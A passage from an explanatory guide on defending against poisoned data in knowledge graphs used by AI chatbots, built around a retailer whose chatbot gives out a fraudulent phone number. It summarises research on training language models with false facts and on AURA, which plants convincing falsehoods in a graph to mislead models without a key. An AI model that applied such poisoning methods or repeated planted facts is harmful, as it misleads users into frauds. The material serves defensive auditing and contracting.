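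These checks take time, so they suit actions that are costly or hard to reverse. If the retailer required a check every time a customer asked about opening hours, its staff would soon approve the requests without reading them.

### False facts learned in training

A wrong number in a database stops affecting answers once it is removed, but one that a model learned in training has no record to correct. It can also influence answers in ways that a direct question doesn't reveal. In Alber and colleagues' study, for example, poisoned medical models did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

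Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, examined how learned falsehoods affect later decisions. They trained eight models on text containing 1,000 false statements for each chosen country, such as the claim that Berlin is the capital of France, and trained matching copies on true statements. They tested the models directly, by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the true and false capitals, and indirectly, through a game. In the game, a simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The program then picks, from a list of eight cities, the one that best fits the answers.

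In the direct test, the models trained on falsehoods preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, their answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the matching copies' answers did. But the share of games that ended with the true capital fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because a mixture of true and false answers could point to a third city. The direct test therefore overstated how often the planted answer would come up in a decision, and it did not reveal the other mistakes.

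False statements could also affect facts that passed the direct test. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases on that test, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one.

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair the damage by training a model on the true statements. When false statements had replaced the true ones in the earlier training text, the repaired model preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But only 10.8% of its games ended with the right city, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing and 88.4% for clean copies given the same extra training. When the false statements had been added beside the true ones, the repaired model got 82.7% of games right. Web text about a well-known fact usually contains both true and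 false claims, so the second result is probably closer to ordinary training. The first could matter more for a small company with only a few pages about it. Both results come from one model, so neither is a reliable forecast for a commercial system.

A second experiment used real misinformation about Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. Police had said that 183 people faced legal action and that 24 of them were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. After training on the posts, 15 of a model's 36 answers included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers included the figure 183, so an auditor who searched for that number would have missed the other eight false answers.

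The retailer's test can detect a phone number that the chatbot learned in training if it includes the records with no number. If the chatbot still tells a customer to call 0808 157 0977 when Tarnbeck's field is empty and it has no web search, the number probably came from training. Correcting the database won't remove it from the model, so the retailer should make the chatbot give out only numbers that the database has just returned. Direct questions can miss what a model has learned, so the test should also include ordinary tasks, such as drafting an email that tells a customer how to arrange a repair.

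## What to require of a data supplier, and how to correct errors

The retailer can make its chatbot withhold a doubtful number, but it can't remove the number from the supplier's graph. Until the supplier removes it, each new delivery may include it again, and other customers will keep using it. The supplier also holds much of what the retailer needs for its own checks, such as the web page each fact came from. The retailer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract.

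### Terms for the contract

| Term | What the retailer could ask for | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Source list | Every site used for contact details, with the date the supplier approved it | Finding sites that outsiders can edit or take over |
| Page-level provenance | The page, time of collection and passage behind each contact detail | Opening the right page without a search |
| Refresh times | The crawler's last visit to that page | Spotting old numbers in records with recent dates |
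| Signed deliveries | A signature on every file and every urgent correction | Rejecting altered or forged files |
| Change log | All values added, removed or changed, and all records merged or renumbered | Comparing deliveries without thousands of false alarms |
| Audit rights | Saved pages and fusion decisions for 500 triples a year, which the retailer picks at random | Checking the supplier's records |
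| Notice of incidents | A warning within 24 hours of finding any planted value, whoever reported it | Withdrawing a value before customers complain |
| Correction deadline | A false contact detail withheld within four hours and corrected within two working days | Limiting how many people receive it |

Incidents need a careful definition. Otherwise, a supplier could treat a planted number as a routine correction and tell only the customer who complained.

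Diffbot's public documentation partly covers the first three terms, but its standard company record doesn't link each fact to a page. Wikidata's public edit history serves as a change log, but nobody is obliged to correct an error for the retailer by a given date. These examples don't show what is common among commercial suppliers. Suppliers can change their documentation at any time, so the contract should include anything the retailer depends on.

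A small retailer may not get all eight terms. It should insist on page-level provenance for contact details and on notice of incidents, because it can't produce either itself. It can compare deliveries if it has no change log, although merged records will then cause extra work.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

The NSA wrote its guidance on AI data security with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance treats three kinds of web data separately.

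| Kind of data | Main risk | Advice to whoever compiles the data | Advice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated, such as the image lists LAION-2B and COYO-700M | Split-view poisoning | Publish hashes, download the items again periodically, remove or review any that changed, and certify the dataset at publication | Check each hash and discard items that fail |
| Collected, such as Wikipedia's snapshots | Frontrunning poisoning | Copy pages in random order, or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them | Use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified |
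| Crawled from the web at large | Both, with no curator to catch false edits | None specific to this kind | Accept only what many sites agree on, and avoid such data without the resources to check it |

A commercial graph may contain all three. Tarnbeck's supplier could take the encyclopedia article from a snapshot, visit a list of approved directories, and search the open web for missing facts. The retailer should ask which method produced each contact detail.

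For crawled data, the agencies consider picking trusted domains by judgement insufficient and recommend relying on agreement between sources instead. That rule would have stopped Drainlist's number, since three other sources gave the true one. However, agreement is weak evidence when sites copy one another, and the rule would also discard true facts about small companies that only one page mentions. The agencies are also too wary of chosen domains for phone numbers, since the company's own site is the best evidence.

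The guidance is stricter about crawled data, advising organizations that can't carry out the necessary checks not to use it until some form of "trust infrastructure" exists. The retailer's plan for auditing one million triples takes about 31 hours at the start and under four hours a week after that, which many companies could manage. A shop that can't spare the time could have its chatbot link to manufacturers' websites instead of giving out numbers.

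The agencies also want users to verify data each time new material enters the system, and to sign the dataset on arrival. This suits a weekly download but not a live query, where the number arrives while the customer is waiting. A retailer that relies on live queries should therefore keep its own confirmed copy of the contact details.

Some of the guidance is less useful here. It treats abrupt, dramatic changes as a sign of an attack and slow ones as a sign of ordinary drift, but one altered phone number among a million triples would fit neither description. It also describes Wikipedia's snapshots as twice-monthly, which is out of date, and misreports Carlini and colleagues' 6.5% success rate as the share of Wikipedia that attackers could poison.

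### What a supplier of billions of facts can certify

The NSA guidance advises buyers to consider requiring providers to state formally that their systems are free from known compromised data. It also recommends that curators certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it.

The first certificate is too easy to give. A supplier that never looks for planted facts doesn't know of any, so Tarnbeck's supplier could have signed it honestly on 7 April, when it delivered Drainlist's number.

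No supplier could honestly give the second for a large graph without adding "to the best of their ability", and those words remove most of its value. Diffbot's glossary implies a graph of 250 billion facts. If a supplier checked 30,000 random facts from a graph that size, at three minutes each, the work would take one person most of a year. Even if all 30,000 were correct, the credible interval would still include an error rate of about one in 10,000, or 25 million false facts across the graph. Diffbot also keeps facts that its own software scores as low as 0.5 out of 1, so it can hardly vouch for each of them.

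A supplier could truthfully certify narrower statements:

- the measured accuracy of each important field, with the date, the sample size and the margin of error
- that it holds a saved page, with a matching hash, for every contact detail
- which checks it made on its sources, such as comparing domain registration dates with approval dates, and when it made them
- that it has withdrawn every value confirmed as false before a stated date

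The retailer can use its audit rights to test all of these. The third would have been especially useful in April, because comparing the dates would have exposed Drainlist. But a supplier that kept all four promises could still deliver a false number from a site that had passed every check.

Elsewhere, the guidance leans towards this kind of certificate. It describes web-scale filtering as a best-effort task and suggests that curators should ideally attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. For example, a supplier could plant 100 false phone numbers in a private copy of its graph and report how many its filters caught. The buyer should ask who chose the numbers, since a supplier could easily choose ones its filters were built to catch.

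### Records that are false on purpose

A supplier may also have deliberately put false records in its feed. Mapmakers have long added invented streets to catch people who copy their maps, and the owner of a graph can do the same with invented links. If another company's system repeats an invented link, it probably used a copy of the graph.

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Making Theft Useless*, point out that this doesn't help when a thief uses the graph privately, because the owner never sees the answers. Their proposal, AURA, adds enough convincing falsehoods to make a stolen graph useless to anyone without a secret key. It works in four steps:

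1. The software looks for the smallest set of entities that together touch every link in the graph.
2. For each of these entities, it creates false links that a prediction model considers likely. A language model also invents similar-sounding entities, which receive copies of the real entity's links.
3. It tests how much each falsehood changes a system's answers, and keeps the most damaging one for each entity.
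4. It attaches an encrypted tag to every item, true or false, in an ordinary-looking field such as "remark". Software with the key reads the tags after each search and drops the false items before the language model sees them.

Wang and colleagues tested AURA with four question sets and four language models. Without the key, the systems gave wrong answers to 94.3% to 95.6% of the questions they had answered correctly from the clean graph. With the key, their answers always matched those from the clean graph but took 1% to 14% longer.

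The false records were also hard to find. In a graph of film facts with 252,145 false triples, two standard detection methods together found only 5.5% of them. A filter based on TransE removed 19.8%, even though the researchers had trained it on the clean graph, which a thief wouldn't have. The system still got 82.3% of the questions wrong after that filtering, so a buyer couldn't expect to clean such a feed without the supplier's help.

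AURA is meant for a company's internal graph and would be riskier in a feed sold to many customers. Every customer would need the key, and any of them could leak it. The protection also works only if all of the customer's software applies the filter. If the retailer moved the data to another database and lost the "remark" field, or trained embeddings on the unfiltered graph, it would use the falsehoods as facts.

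A buyer should ask whether the feed contains false records planted as markers, how many, and in which fields. The contract should ban them from contact details, payment details and medical facts. It should also specify how to filter them out after an export and what happens to the key that identifies them when the contract ends. An invented company is a safer marker than a false fact about a real one, because few customers will ask about it.

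These records also complicate an audit, because the supplier could excuse any mistake afterwards by calling it deliberate. To prevent this, the supplier can give the auditor a hash of the full list of these records before the audit and reveal the list after it.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets rules for data and accuracy in high-risk systems, but they don't apply yet because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists recruitment, education and law enforcement among the sensitive uses and medical devices among the regulated products. The original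 dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, and older compliance guides may still give them.

A system that ranks job applicants using a crawled graph of people and employers would probably be high-risk, while a chatbot that gives out pump makers' phone numbers normally would not.

The current text of *Article 10*, which the European Commission publishes with a short summary, requires developers to manage the origin and preparation of their data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The article covers data for training, validating and testing a system, but doesn't clearly cover a feed that the finished system consults. The summary applies the requirements to all datasets used in high-risk systems, but the Commission notes that its summaries aren't legally binding.

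Article 15 is more likely to cover a live feed. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, as resilient as possible to errors, and able to resist outsiders who try to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Its passage on data poisoning mentions only training data, but the article also requires measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model fail. A false triple from a feed might count as such an input. No court can have settled this, because the duty hasn't taken effect.

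The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products. Under the amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems that meet certain conditions under that Act will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This rule doesn't cover the accuracy requirements, so a buyer shouldn't take meeting those conditions as evidence that a feed is correct.

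The developer of a high-risk system will also need a written agreement with third parties that supply its tools, services or components. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the developer needs to comply. The list of supplies doesn't mention data, but the think tank CERRE's policy paper *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) reads the Act's cooperation rules as covering "input suppliers", and a data feed delivered on request looks much like a service. The amending law adds fines for breaking the agreement requirement. The requirement doesn't apply to tools and services offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, so it may not cover Wikidata.

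The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies, but only to information about people. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected without undue delay. Under *Article 19*, whoever is responsible for the data must then tell each recipient about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Whoever is responsible must also name the recipients if the person asks. A supplier with a list of paying customers would find it hard to argue that telling them was impossible, but it can tell the right ones only if it has recorded who received what. The UK's version of the law imposes the same duty in *Rectification and erasure*.

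These duties therefore apply to a wrong photograph or nationality in a person's record. They usually don't apply to the main phone number of a company like Tarnbeck, although they may apply to a sole trader's number.

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR gives Tarnbeck Pumps a way to make the supplier correct its number, so the retailer should put a duty to correct it in the contract. The EU is considering changes to the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that talks with the other EU institutions would follow. In mid-November the changes were still only planned, according to *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

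### Correcting Tarnbeck's number

Suppose the retailer had skipped its audit, and from 7 April its chatbot had given Drainlist's false number, 0808 157 0977, to the ten people a day who asked for Tarnbeck's number. If Tarnbeck complained to the retailer and the supplier on the morning of 21 April, just after that week's delivery, 140 people would already have received the false number. Another 70 would receive it if the retailer and the supplier waited for the next delivery to correct it.

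The retailer first blocks 0808 157 0977 in everything the chatbot writes and sends people who ask for Tarnbeck to the company's website. This takes minutes and can be done before anyone decides which number is right. The supplier withholds the number from live queries and sends a signed withdrawal notice to every customer that received it. The retailer and the supplier both save the record, the crawled page and the relevant chat logs before changing anything, because the police or a bank may need them.

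The supplier then has to confirm that the complaint is genuine, because a fraudster could email it a false "correction" instead of buying a domain. It should contact Tarnbeck using details it recorded before the dispute, and compare the number with the one on Tarnbeck's own website. The supplier may withhold a number because of an unconfirmed complaint, but should not replace it until the complaint is confirmed.

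The provenance record shows that the false phone number came from Drainlist and that the fusion rule selected it because it was the newest value. The supplier uses the record to search for other facts taken from Drainlist since the domain changed hands on 2 April, other companies with the same phone number, and other cases in which the rule selected a value from one new page over the value on several older pages. The last search may find frauds unrelated to Drainlist.

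It is better to restore only Tarnbeck's old number, 0808 157 0142, as a new signed entry, and leave the false one in the log marked as withdrawn. Restoring the whole graph as it stood before 7 April would also remove the false number, but it would undo three weekly deliveries, with about 900 changes to contact details in the retailer's feed alone, most of them probably correct. A full rollback makes more sense when a broken extractor has spoiled thousands of records and nobody knows which. The supplier also has to change the fusion rule, since otherwise another fraudster can use it.

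The retailer searches its chat logs for everyone who received the false number. It tells them the number was fraudulent, gives them the right one, and advises anyone who paid or gave card details to call their bank. If some of the chats were anonymous, it also posts a notice on its website. The supplier gives its other customers the dates of the affected deliveries so they can warn people too, and reports the number to the phone company that provides it.

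Correcting the graph doesn't correct the copies that people and software have made from it.

| Copy | What to do |
|---|---|
| Saved chatbot answers and search indexes | Delete entries that contain the false number and rebuild the index |
| GraphRAG summaries that mention Tarnbeck | Generate them again from the corrected triples |
| Embeddings trained since 7 April | Retrain them if the false triple was in the training data |
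| A language model trained on the feed | Let it give out only numbers that the database has just returned, and correct the text before the next training run |
| Backups | Apply the list of withdrawn values whenever someone restores one |
| The price-comparison site and the buying guide that copied the number | Ask the owners to correct them, and record both as copies |

Drainlist still shows the false number, so if the supplier only deleted the triple, the next crawl would restore it. The supplier therefore suspends Drainlist as a source and adds a rule to its fusion software that rejects 0808 157 0977 for company 4471, whichever page gives it. The rule will also block the number when the crawler finds the buying guide in May. It applies only to Tarnbeck because phone companies reassign numbers, and another business may later use this one legitimately. For the same reason, the retailer should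 eventually lift its block on the number.

After the next build, and again after the May crawl, the retailer looks up Tarnbeck's record and asks the chatbot for the number in several ways. If 0808 157 0977 has returned, the change log should show which page it came from.
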